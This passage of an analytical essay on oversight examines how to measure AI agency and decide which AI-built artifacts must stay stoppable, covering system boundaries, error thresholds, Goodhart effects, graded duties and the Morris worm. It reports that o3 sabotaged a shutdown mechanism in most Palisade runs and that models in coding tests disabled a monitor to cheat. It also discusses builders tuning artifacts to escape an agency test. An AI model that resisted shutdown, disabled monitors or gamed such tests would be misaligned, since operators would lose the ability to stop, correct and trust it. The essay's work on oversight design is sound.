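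Chiappetta and Mahari build this dependence into their proposal, because they expect memory, planning depth and freedom to use tools to affect the score. Suppose the materials-ordering model scores 3 on all five dimensions, so that its average of 3 puts it at the second-highest of their five levels. If removing its memory cuts temporal commitment to 0, the average falls to 2.4 and the system drops a level, even though its weights haven't changed. Anyone who later reconnects the memory restores the higher level.

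The evidence therefore supports scoring the artifact as it will run, with its prompt, tools, memory and any other models it works with. An overseer would have to repeat the test whenever any of these changed. Deciding what counts as part of the artifact, for example whether to include a supplier's program that it exchanges data with, is a separate problem.

### Weak and erratic agents

Tests that count successes could easily exempt a weak agent from the safety requirements. In the blind goal-directedness tasks, Llama-3.2-11B carried out fewer undesired actions than any other agent, although it intended such actions in most of the tasks. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this gap between intention and action to limited capability. A better tool for clicking on the right part of the screen might be enough to turn many of those intentions into actions.

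Even a strong model can look aimless in an unfamiliar setting. When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of the grid that the model had not yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, also returned to known dead ends and unnecessarily repeated parts of its route. The researchers left this setting out of their main study because they could not distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. For the same reason, an overseer should be reluctant to exempt an artifact from inheriting safety properties because it looked aimless in such a trial.

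Erratic behaviour is a related problem. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Across scientific questions, coding tasks and safety questions, models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

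An incoherent model can still have a goal. Suppose the materials-ordering model gets each order right 98% of the time, with random mistakes. Scoring a correct order as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its squared bias is 0.02², or 0.0004, and its variance is 0.98 × 0.02, or 0.0196. Its incoherence is therefore 98%, although it pursues its task almost perfectly. A model that gets only 10% of orders right has an incoherence of 10%. The measure describes how a system fails, and an overseer who used it to measure agency would exempt the more reliable model.

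Calculating bias also requires a known correct answer, and open-ended tasks often have none.

A model's written plans are an unreliable measure of its goal-directedness. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) tested language models on the board game Risk and counted how often their plans mentioned the final objective. Gemini's did so 58.5% of the time, Claude's 3.1% and GPT-5.1's 0.4%. The models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and 4.1 on other turns, so the wording of the plans has some connection with play. But they still gained about 79% as much territory on turns without a mention, and a model can try to win without stating that goal in its plan.

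*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where a distracted agent's goal has disappeared from the text the model is working from and cases where the goal is still there but the model has lost track of what it refers to. The materials-ordering model might forget its spending limit, or remember the limit and apply it to the wrong building. Both failures would lower a score for keeping to the goal, but the model could still go on placing orders, and the operators would still need to be able to stop it.

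## Where an artifact begins and ends

All of these measures apply to a system whose boundaries someone has already chosen. The materials-ordering artifact might be the model's weights, the program that runs them, or both together with a memory file and a supplier's website. The score can differ in each case even if the weights are the same, so an overseer has to decide what the artifact includes before interpreting its score.

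### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices the observer makes first. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on one of the observer's choices.

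In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Software has the same ambiguity. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), Jiang considers a learning program that processes its observations before using them. An observer can assign this step to the agent or to the environment, and the calculated value of the best actions generally changes with the choice. But many algorithms behave identically wherever the observer places the boundary, so changing the description need not change what the program does.

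The second condition separates a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that falls over when a wrecking ball hits it. The energy for the fall comes from the ball, so the wall is not the source of the action. To draw this distinction in general, Abel and colleagues use the causal experiments of Kenton and colleagues, but the results of those experiments depend on which variables the observer includes.

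The observer has to choose which goals to consider because any behaviour fits some goal, as in the example of the twitching robot. To exclude trivial goals, they need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

Whether an artifact counts as adapting depends on which changes the observer includes. When the route planner gets a new map, for example, the observer can include any change in its output or only a change in its policy.

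### Whether the conclusion follows

The examples make a good case that every verdict needs a frame, but not that every verdict changes with the frame. Suppose a program on the building site displays the same warning all day and takes no input. If the overseer draws the boundary around that program, nothing it does could count as adapting to its surroundings, so it fails the fourth condition on any reading. Abel and colleagues' claims allow for this. They say that adaptation depends on the frame for "many" systems, and they claim only that the source of action depends on it in some cases. An overseer could therefore try several reasonable frames and accept a verdict that is the same in all of them.

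Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is harder to accept. Their examples show that alternatives exist, but an observer may have good reasons to prefer one of them. Bohr's stick example suggests one such reason, since the right boundary depends on what the person is doing with the stick. They describe their argument as philosophical, offer no formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. In practice, this is a problem because a bad choice can hide an agent completely.

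### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an actor-critic system from reinforcement learning, which has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each available action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. If R is the actual reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, the critic maximises −(R − Y)², a measure of its accuracy, while the actor maximises Y.

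Suppose such a system is learning to operate a crane. It can swing a load slowly or fast, and it gets a reward of 1 if the load lands in the right place and 0 otherwise. The success rates are invented. In calm weather, a slow swing works 90% of the time and a fast one 60%. In strong wind, the slow swing works only 40% of the time.

| Conditions | Prediction for slow swing | Prediction for fast swing | Actor's choice |
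|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.9 | 0.6 | Slow |
| Windy | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fast |
| Windy, with the critic's predictions held fixed | 0.9 | 0.6 | Slow |

The last row shows that the actor follows only the critic's numbers, even when they are wrong, and doesn't respond to the wind itself. The critic responds to the wind, but it scores the same for correctly predicting a failure as for correctly predicting a success, so it gains nothing from a well-placed load. Yet together they switch to the better swing when the weather changes.

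Kenton and colleagues apply their algorithms to all the variables and correctly find two agents, an actor that pursues high predictions and a critic that pursues accurate ones. But it is easy to draw a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism. A standard analysis of incentives then looks for variables on a path from the agent's decision to its goal. The critic's prediction affects its accuracy directly, not through the position of the load or the reward, so the diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them.

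A coarser diagram avoids the mistake by leaving out the critic. It contains only the action, the resulting state and the reward, and it shows a single agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues present this diagram as accurate but less detailed. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is a valid simplification of the two-part model. Both descriptions predict the same choice no matter how someone changes the effects of the actions or the rewards for the results. The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly and that the actor always follows it, so the single-agent description only approximates a real system.

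An overseer who tested the two parts separately might exempt both, because one makes forecasts and the other finds the largest number in a list. Anyone checking a collection of AI-built programs could make the same error, since few programs look dangerous without the programs that act on their output.

### How the list of variables assigns the roles

Leaving a variable out of the model can also attribute agency to the wrong part of a system. In Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example, the thermometer counts as a decision when the model omits the designer's blueprint. If the model includes the blueprint but omits whether the readings are correct, the thermometer counts as the goal instead. If the model includes both, the thermometer is neither a decision nor a goal.

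In general, if the model omits a goal, the method treats the goal's direct causes as goals, and if the model omits a decision, it treats the decision's direct effects as decisions. For example, an overseer who recorded deliveries to the building site but not the orders behind them might classify the deliveries as decisions and look for an agent at the haulage firm.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that represent things the observer cares about and that the observer knows how to measure and change. This advice rules out careless models but doesn't single out one correct model, and they acknowledge that the model's level of detail may affect whether the method finds an agent.

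### Counting agents by their goals

Another way to set boundaries is to group together everything that pursues the same goal. Kenton and colleagues' second algorithm does this, but they point out that it fails in an assistance game, where a person knows what they want and a robot has to infer it from the person's choices. Because both have the same utility function, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues leave fixing this to future work.

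The error would be serious for an inheritance rule, because a robot that perfectly shared its operator's goal would be part of the same agent as the operator. Requiring that agent to accept shutdown from the people in charge would then make little sense, since one of those people would be part of it.

A shared goal also doesn't guarantee that two systems act as one. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a small game, which we can apply to two cranes. The cranes earn 2 points if both use the south gate, 1 point if both use the north gate, and nothing if they use different gates. If both are using the north gate, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both cranes would always choose the south gate. Treating the cranes as one agent therefore gives a wrong prediction, even though their goals are identical. The prediction becomes accurate if each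 crane chooses expecting the other to adjust. Whether the cranes count as one agent depends on how they take each other into account as well as on their goals.

### Parts and wholes in systems built by AI

Suppose an AI system writes a ten-line script that sends each incoming message to a language model on another company's server and carries out whatever command comes back. On its own, the script is as mechanical as the backup script. The model alone can return text but can't order anything, so its MEG score for the deliveries is zero. Together they form the materials-ordering agent, but an overseer who inspects only the file the AI system wrote would exempt the script.

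Whether to count the whole model as part of an artifact that calls it depends on how much the model's replies can change what the artifact does. A backup script, for example, might call a model once a night to write a one-line summary for its log. Including the whole model would be a mistake here because the script copies the same files regardless of the summary, even though the model could do far more.

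In a model with memory and tools, the goal may not be in any part an overseer would think to test. Suppose the model once wrote in its memory file that it should always favour one supplier. The file alone is only text, and the model shows no such preference when the overseer tests it with an empty memory, but the model with the file favours the supplier for months. This might continue after someone replaces the model with a newer one that reads the same file, much as some models in the experiments by Menon and colleagues continued a predecessor's drift. *How to Count AIs* compares such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one.

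Knowledge of the task can be just as spread out. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of agents in which a planner holds the task breakdown, a solver a draft, a reviewer the criticism and a memory the current state. The group can achieve more than any of its members, so testing each member's understanding of the whole task would underestimate the group.

The most difficult case is a group of small programs that work together. One might report when timber runs low, another might find the cheapest supplier, and a third might place the order. Each is about as simple as the thermostat rule. Together they keep the site supplied and recover when a supplier fails, so they form an optimizing system in Flint's sense. But if none of the programs ever changes its policy, the group may still be exempt under the causal definition. Whether the group must inherit safety properties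 therefore depends on which measure is used as well as where the boundary is drawn.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest testing whether a group forms a collective agent by modelling it as one agent and checking whether the model predicts how the group reacts to changes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute, and then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might. When each country used the median vote, treating it as a single agent reduced the prediction error by 88.6%, compared with assuming that the preferences had not changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the single-agent model did 9.3% worse than that assumption. Similarly, a hundred programs could form a collective agent under one way of combining their outputs but not another, even if an overseer found nothing unusual in any of them.

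Groups of language models can change character even more easily. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a guessing game in which ten copies of GPT-4.1 had to pick numbers that added up to a hidden target. The models could not communicate, didn't know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl tested whether the group's behaviour contained information about its future that no single member provided. Groups with plain instructions showed some of this joint structure but little coordination. When Riedl gave each model a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the models took on stable, complementary roles that served the task.

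The prompts alone made this difference, so groups also need to be tested with their real prompts. High joint information does not by itself show agency, because a device with no goal can have the maximum amount. For example, two random number generators could be connected to a lock that opens when both produce the same digit, 0 or 1. Neither digit alone helps predict whether the lock will open, but the two together determine it.

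### Conventions for drawing the line

An overseer could avoid some of these disputes by adopting a fixed convention. The simplest is to judge whatever a builder deploys together as one artifact. This is easy to check, and it would cover a model deployed with its memory and tools. But it would leave out the language model on another company's server, and it would separate the three supply programs if the builder installed them on different days. It would also combine a backup script and a thermostat rule that come in the same package. Since the verdict would depend on packaging, a builder could choose the packaging to influence it.

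Judging everything that shares a feedback loop as one system follows the actual connections more closely. The critic influences the actor, whose actions produce the rewards that train the critic, so the pair would count as one system. The three supply programs would too, since each order changes the stock that the first program measures. But the loop also runs through the suppliers, the timber and the operators who read the reports. Even if the overseer counted only software, two programs bidding against each other for the same timber would form one system despite their opposed goals.

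Some safety methods depend on keeping such systems apart. In debate, two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that this method could fail if the debaters colluded and in effect became a single agent. A convention that treated the debaters as one system simply because they respond to each other could not distinguish a working debate from a failed one. It would also miss harmful systems that have no feedback loop, such as a planner that sends routes to driverless lorries and receives no information about the result.

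*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal boundary around an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. The law would recognise the corporation's actions only if they carried its digital certificate. The AI systems running it would want to protect its money and computing power, so they should share control only with systems that have the same goals. Corporations that chose badly would tend to fail, so over time the legal boundary should come to match a coherent set of goals. This might work for contracts and debts, but an overseer needs a verdict before release, when competition hasn't yet sorted out the boundaries. The certificate also wouldn't cover everything a program can do, since a program can operate a crane or mislead a foreman without one.

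### Fixing the frame by the purpose of the rule

A verdict that depends on a frame can still be useful if there is a good reason for choosing that frame. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road has a speed of zero relative to its driver. Speed limits use the speed relative to the road, and this choice is not arbitrary, because that speed matters to a pedestrian in front of the lorry.

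*How to Count AIs* draws boundaries for legal liability around shared goals, because the purpose is deterrence. Suppose the law punishes Anna for something her twin sister Betty did. If Betty cares only about herself, the punishment won't deter her, so the law should treat the twins separately. But if both are satisfied whenever either of them succeeds, Anna may gladly take the blame, and the law has to treat them as one.

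An inheritance rule is meant to preserve the operators' ability to stop and correct what an AI system has built. An overseer could therefore identify the effects that operators need to be able to stop, and count as part of the artifact every component that could continue or restart them. For the materials orders, the artifact would include the script, its connection to the language model, the memory file and any scheduler that restarts the script. It would exclude the suppliers, and it would also exclude the model's work for other customers, because cutting the connection is enough to stop the orders.

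This approach can give different boundaries for different duties. To stop the crane during training, operators only need to halt the actor. To correct its behaviour, they also have to change the critic, which would otherwise train the actor back into its old behaviour. For a duty not to manipulate people, the boundary has to include any component that writes messages to the staff, even one that never places an order.

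The purpose leaves some questions open. If the artifact has hired a haulage firm that keeps delivering after the artifact stops, the overseer has to decide whether the firm's scheduling software belongs inside the boundary, and two careful overseers might disagree. They would also need to decide which goals and which kinds of adaptation count as signs of agency, since a boundary settles only the first of the four conditions that Abel and colleagues list.

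The shutdown test has to use the same boundary that the overseer chooses for the artifact. *How to Count AIs* describes experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when asked to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. The wording might have affected the models for other reasons, but the results suggest that some of them treat the loss of one copy differently from the loss of all copies. An artifact that lets operators stop one copy during a test might therefore resist when they try to stop every copy.

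## Turning a score into a rule: thresholds, errors and a builder that knows the test

Once an overseer has decided what an artifact includes, most measures give it a score on a scale, but an inheritance rule still has to specify which artifacts it binds. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how badly a mouse must want cheese before it counts as wanting it, and there is no formula for deciding that. It is more practical for the overseer to ask how likely it must be that an artifact is an agent before the benefits of treating it as one outweigh the drawbacks.

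### A threshold from the costs of error

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as if the less likely case were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Let *p* be the probability that an artifact is an agent. Treating it as one costs (1 − *p*) · C_FP on average, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Exempting it costs *p* · C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. The overseer should therefore treat the artifact as an agent when *p* exceeds

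C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed agent is 99 times as costly as a burdened tool, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01.

Suppose a full safety evaluation costs £5,000 and would prevent £500,000 of harm if the artifact is an agent. (All sums of money in this section are invented.) A false positive wastes £5,000. A missed agent costs £495,000, not £500,000, because evaluating it would also have cost £5,000. Elkan warns that cost tables easily become contradictory when their entries use different baselines, which this subtraction avoids. A missed agent therefore costs 99 times as much as a false positive, so the threshold is 0.01.

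The threshold should also vary with the harm an artifact could do. If leaving a crane controller unevaluated could lead to £5 million of harm, the threshold for evaluating it falls to 0.001. For a program that labels photographs of the building site and could cause at most £10,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 0.5.

### Rare agents and false alarms

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000,000 artifacts, 1% of them are agents, and a test is right 95% of the time on each kind.

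| | Flagged | Exempted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Tools | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

Only about 16% of the flagged artifacts are agents, because there are so many more tools to misclassify. The test is still useful because 16% is well above the 1% threshold for evaluating an artifact, and the 0.05% chance that an unflagged artifact is an agent is well below it. The test's two kinds of error cost £247.5 million each, or £495 million in total. Evaluating every artifact would waste £4.95 billion on tools, and evaluating none would lose the same amount through missed agents.

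The test can change the decision only if agents make up between about 0.05% and about 16% of artifacts. If they are rarer, even a flagged artifact falls below the threshold, and if they are more common, even an unflagged one exceeds it.

False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a computer network with a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm for only one in 100,000 harmless entries, a third of its alarms are false. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expects the security officer to stop paying attention. Safety evaluators might also become careless if 84% of the artifacts flagged as agents are harmless tools. Catching every agent would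 raise the share of agents among flagged artifacts only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%.

How much a false positive matters depends on the duty a flag imposes. If a flagged artifact only needs a stop command costing £5, the 49,500 false positives cost £247,500. Requiring a full evaluation instead would cost a thousand times as much, delay the harmless tools, and take evaluators away from the 9,500 agents.

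The light duty also has a much lower threshold. If a stop command would prevent half of the harm (£250,000), it is worth adding whenever the chance of agency exceeds 1 in 50,000. The exempted artifacts in the example have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being agents, so they should get stop commands too, and the test makes no difference. Elkan describes an even simpler case, in which binding a tool costs no more than leaving it alone, so the best policy is to bind everything. The crane software may well be such a case, since operators want to be able to stop a crane whether or not its controller is an agent.

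### Which scores are probabilities

The formula from Orseau and colleagues gives a probability of agency directly, but it assumes that half of all systems are agents. Elkan proves how to correct a probability for a different base rate. If the original rate is one half and the true rate is *b*, the corrected probability is

*p*′ = *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)).

With a base rate of 1%, the score of the triangle that goes straight to a balloon drops from 0.999 to about 0.905. When the thermostat rule's two descriptions are equally long, its score drops from 0.5 to 0.01, which is exactly the threshold for a full evaluation. A one-bit difference in description length moves that score to 0.005 or 0.02, so the choice of programming language could decide whether the two-line thermostat rule needs a £5,000 evaluation.

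The correction assumes that only the proportion of agents has changed, and that each group still behaves as modeled. Real tools may behave differently from the reaction tables in the gridworld. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the cost ratio can serve as the threshold without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. If a test is calibrated, then a fifth of the artifacts to which it gives a 0.2 probability of being agents, for example, really are agents. To check this, an overseer needs artifacts whose status people agree on, but people disagree about the thermostat rule, the planner and the crane policy.

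The other measures don't give a probability of agency at all.

| Measure | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | Nats | How much better a goal predicts the choices than chance does |
| Causal definition | Yes or no | Whether the policy adapts when its effects change |
| Optimization power | Bits | How unlikely so good an outcome is by default |
| Test for internal search | Yes or no | Whether the system searches, which may not be the same as agency |
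| Xu and Rivera's classifier | Probability | Whether training used sparse rewards |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Ten correct choices by the thermostat rule score 6.9 nats, or odds of 1,024 to 1. These odds are relative to random choice, so an overseer who wants to distinguish a goal-directed artifact from an ordinary tool could easily misread them.

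An overseer could convert any score into a probability by recording what share of known examples with that score are agents. Similarly, Elkan recommends keeping the ranking from a naive Bayesian classifier and finding the best cut-off by experiment, because these classifiers usually rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Either method works only if a higher score means the same thing for different artifacts.

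### Comparing artifacts of different sizes

Raw MEG scores fail this condition because their upper bound grows with the number of decisions and options. Suppose the thermostat rule makes 100 choices, each with only one right setting. It scores 69.3 nats. The language model places 20 orders, choosing from 16 suppliers each time. It picks the cheapest supplier 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 15. It scores 43.5 nats if the target is whether the order goes to the cheapest supplier. The thermostat rule ranks higher largely because its trial includes more decisions.

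Dividing each score by its upper bound, which MacDermott and colleagues don't propose, would remove the effect of trial length. The thermostat rule would then score 1 and the language model 43.5/55.5, or 0.78, so any threshold low enough to include the language model would also include the thermostat rule.

The division also introduces new problems:

- **The bound depends on which decisions count.** If the overseer also counts 80 two-way choices about the wording of the orders, none of which affects the supplier, the bound doubles and the language model's score falls to 0.39.
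- **Some goals can't reach the bound.** A mouse with two equally good moves out of four may never make a mistake and still score only 0.5. Dividing by the highest attainable score would fix this, but gives 0/0 in the grid without cheese.
- **The ratio hides how much evidence there is.** An overseer who estimates MEG from recorded runs could give a score of 1 to a system after a single correct two-way choice, which a random system would also make half the time.

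An overseer could reduce these problems by comparing only artifacts that do the same kind of task in the same trial, and by reporting the number of decisions alongside the ratio. A single threshold for cranes, thermostats and purchasing programs is much harder to justify.

### Selection without intent

The calculations so far assume that artifacts don't change in response to the test. But a builder who knows the test can design an artifact to be exempt, which saves time and money. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Two of them, called regressional and extremal, require only that someone uses the measure to select.

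Regressional Goodhart arises from errors in a measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are better than average, but usually not the best players. Similarly, some of the artifacts with the lowest agency scores are more agentic than their scores indicate.

Suppose a builder drafts several versions of every program and keeps whichever one can go into use soonest. Because flagged versions have to wait, this habit favours versions that the test has wrongly exempted, even if the builder isn't trying to avoid the rule or doesn't know about it. If the test misses 5% of agents and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 versions of an agent is 64%. In the base-rate example, about 6,400 agents would be wrongly exempted instead of 500. Real versions of one program resemble each other, so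 the errors would be less independent and the effect smaller.

The harm from such selection depends on the size of the errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a measure as the sum of the true quantity and an error. If both follow a bell curve and the true quantity varies more than the error, strong selection still improves the true quantity, though usually by less than the measured improvement. For example, if the error is independent and has a quarter of the true quantity's variance, a score 10 points below average means about 8 points less agency. But if very large errors are fairly common, extreme scores mostly reflect errors. In one of the paper's cases, stronger selection drives the true quantity to its minimum.

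MEG could score a goal-directed system too low when the search for its unknown utility function fails, so an overseer should not treat an unusually low score as especially reassuring.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases where the usual relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits. A test that works on today's scripts and agents might fail in the same way on the new designs that an inheritance rule encourages.

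### When the builder responds to the rule

In the other two variants, someone acts on the system rather than only selecting from it. In causal Goodhart, an action changes the measure without the usual change in the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from training language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that rates answers may learn to reward length, and selecting by its ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

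In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case aside because its models weren't powerful enough, but warned that later models might be. In Hudson's more recent coding tests, language models often disabled a monitor so they could cheat. An overseer therefore should not assume that a capable builder will leave the test intact.

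*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and the other can spend resources to change a case before the decision. In its example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in their homes, which correlates with success. Parents could respond by buying books that nobody reads.

In this model, the second player spends up to the value of being accepted. A builder would therefore spend up to £5,000 per artifact to avoid a full evaluation, but only £5 to avoid a stop command. If lowering a score by one point costs £1,000, a builder would lower it by up to five points to avoid the evaluation, and the overseer could allow for this by setting the line for exemption five points lower. But builders of tools that score just below the old line would then have to pay for changes or accept the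 duty. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for certain kinds of costs, but prove that finding even an approximately best rule is computationally intractable in general.

Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable alternative. Hardt and colleagues point out that the rule may leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. An AI system that submits thousands of artifacts would have many decisions to infer it from.

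A better defence is to choose features that make the artifact safer when a builder changes them. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that cause an outcome from those that only correlate with it. In the paper's example, a higher income may help someone repay a loan, while education may only correlate with repayment because both depend on social background. An applicant who raises their income to satisfy the bank becomes more likely to repay.

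One feature an inheritance rule could test is whether an artifact can act without a person's approval. A builder that adds a real approval step to gain exemption also gives people more control, whereas a change that lowers only an abstract agency score may leave the artifact just as dangerous. This is a reason to base the rule on what makes artifacts dangerous, even where that differs from the best definition of agency.

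### What the overseer can fix in advance

The builder should not supply any of the test's inputs that the overseer can choose. These differ between measures.

| Measure | Inputs to fix before the builder starts |
|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Goals, device descriptions, prior weights, programming language, base rate |
| MEG | Decisions, targets, utility functions, simulated environment |
| Causal definition | Variables, which of them are mechanisms, changes to test, length of a round |
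| Optimization power | Possible outcomes, preference ordering, default |
| Internal search | What counts as a plan, methods of inspection, required strength of evidence |

The labels in the third row can change the result. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can write essentially the same model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. The overseer must also set a convention for where the artifact's boundary lies.

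The builder still controls some inputs, especially the artifact's design and the number of versions tried. The overseer can require a record of every version and judge the whole series, not just the one that passes. The overseer could also publish the range of trial conditions but draw the specific ones at random after the builder submits the artifact, so that even a builder who knows the rule can't tailor the artifact to those conditions.

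Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several measures may make selection less harmful. Combining them helps most when the measures fail for different reasons. Two behavioural scores from the same simulator could both miss a goal that the artifact has no chance to pursue there, so inspecting the artifact's internals would add more than a second behavioural score.

Random checks of exempted artifacts would show whether selection is weakening the test. In the base-rate example, if the overseer fully evaluated a random 1% of these artifacts, or about 9,400, it should find about five agents. If selection had raised the number of missed agents to 6,400, it should find about 64. The checks would add about 16% to the number of evaluations, and they work only if a full evaluation can recognise an agent.

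### Graded duties instead of a single line

With a single threshold, a tiny change in the probability that an artifact is an agent can decide whether it faces every duty or none. The overseer could instead give each duty its own threshold, equal to the duty's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the artifact is an agent. In the table below, each duty prevents part of the harm that the cheaper duties don't prevent.

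| Duty | Cost | Further harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | £5 | £250,000 | 0.00002 |
| Record of all actions | £500 | £100,000 | 0.005 |
| Full evaluation | £5,000 | £150,000 | 0.033 |

The threshold for a full evaluation rises from 0.01 to 0.033 because the lighter duties have removed much of the danger. The thermostat rule, with a corrected probability of 0.01, would need a stop command and a record of its actions but no evaluation. An artifact that the test flags has a 16% chance of being an agent and would face all three duties. Mistakes near a threshold matter less, and a builder has less to gain from crossing any one of them. But the overseer still needs calibrated probabilities and must now defend three thresholds.

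Several proposals grade duties without probabilities. Chiappetta and Mahari present the five levels of their averaged score as thresholds for oversight, not as claims about what a system is. But an average can hide the property that matters for a particular duty. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions and separates behaviour during tasks from behaviour while the system is idle. Task agents such as Claude Code scored 2.3 to 2.4 during tasks and 0.6 to 1.9 while idle, and everything they did while idle came from schedules set by users. Of the six systems, only a companion system called Airi kept acting while idle without such triggers. An overseer could use this difference, since an artifact that starts acting on its own needs a stop command that works at any time.

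Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and propose certificates that state an agent's level. If duties followed this scale, a purchasing model that waits for approval of each order would have lighter duties than the same model ordering while people only watch. The user's role is easier to check than a system's goal, but the certificate would be wrong once someone removed the approval step.

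The EU's AI Act also uses risk tiers, combined with separate obligations for companies that provide models, build systems or deploy them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this approach arguably suitable for traditional and generative AI, but argues that agents widen the gaps in what these companies know about each other's roles. An AI system that builds an agent from another company's model would add one more party to this chain. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) proposes that product safety law, with added audits, should largely cover robots and agents confined to a specified domain. The regulator would then check whether the system stayed within that domain, which is much easier to establish than whether it had a goal.

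The inheritance duty, which requires an artifact to build only safe agents, is hard to vary by tier. A low-tier artifact might have a working stop command and still be able to start other programs that lack one. If its low score exempted it from the duty, everything it built would fall outside the rule. The duty would have to apply to any artifact that can start other programs, whatever its score.

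## Rules that do not measure goal-directedness

The duty to build only safe agents must apply regardless of an artifact's agency score, and other duties might not need a score either. If an overseer can check directly whether an artifact is dangerous or hard to stop, measuring goal-directedness may be unnecessary or may test for the wrong thing.

### Whether agency is the right property

The argument against testing for agency has three premises:

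1. The inheritance rule exists to prevent harm that people cannot stop.
2. Some artifacts without goals can cause such harm.
3. A rule should test for the property that makes the rule necessary.

If these are all true, the overseer should test whether people can stop an artifact, not whether it is an agent.

The Morris worm is the usual example of a goalless program that people could not stop. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988, and it copied itself from computer to computer over the early internet. It got in by exploiting flaws in common network programs, guessing passwords, and using connections between machines that accepted each other's users without a password. Morris wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, and it didn't delete any files. But so many copies piled up that machines at universities, military sites and medical research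 centres slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

Much of the damage came from the worm's rule for reinfecting machines. Before installing itself on a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. Administrators could have kept it out by making their machines falsely report a running copy, so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven. A machine that received 70 visits would therefore end up with about ten extra copies. Shutting down a machine killed its copies, but other machines soon reinfected it. Morris and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the instructions arrived too late because the network was clogged.

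Whether the worm had a goal depends on the measure. Under the causal definition it wasn't an agent on its own, because it kept copying itself after this had started to crash the machines it needed. A program that adapted would have slowed down. Flint's test gives a different answer, because the network tends to return to its infected state after someone cleans one machine. A test for internal search might also flag the worm, since its password guesser tried one candidate after another until one matched. The worm therefore supports a more careful version of the second premise, that some programs a reasonable measure would exempt are very hard to stop.

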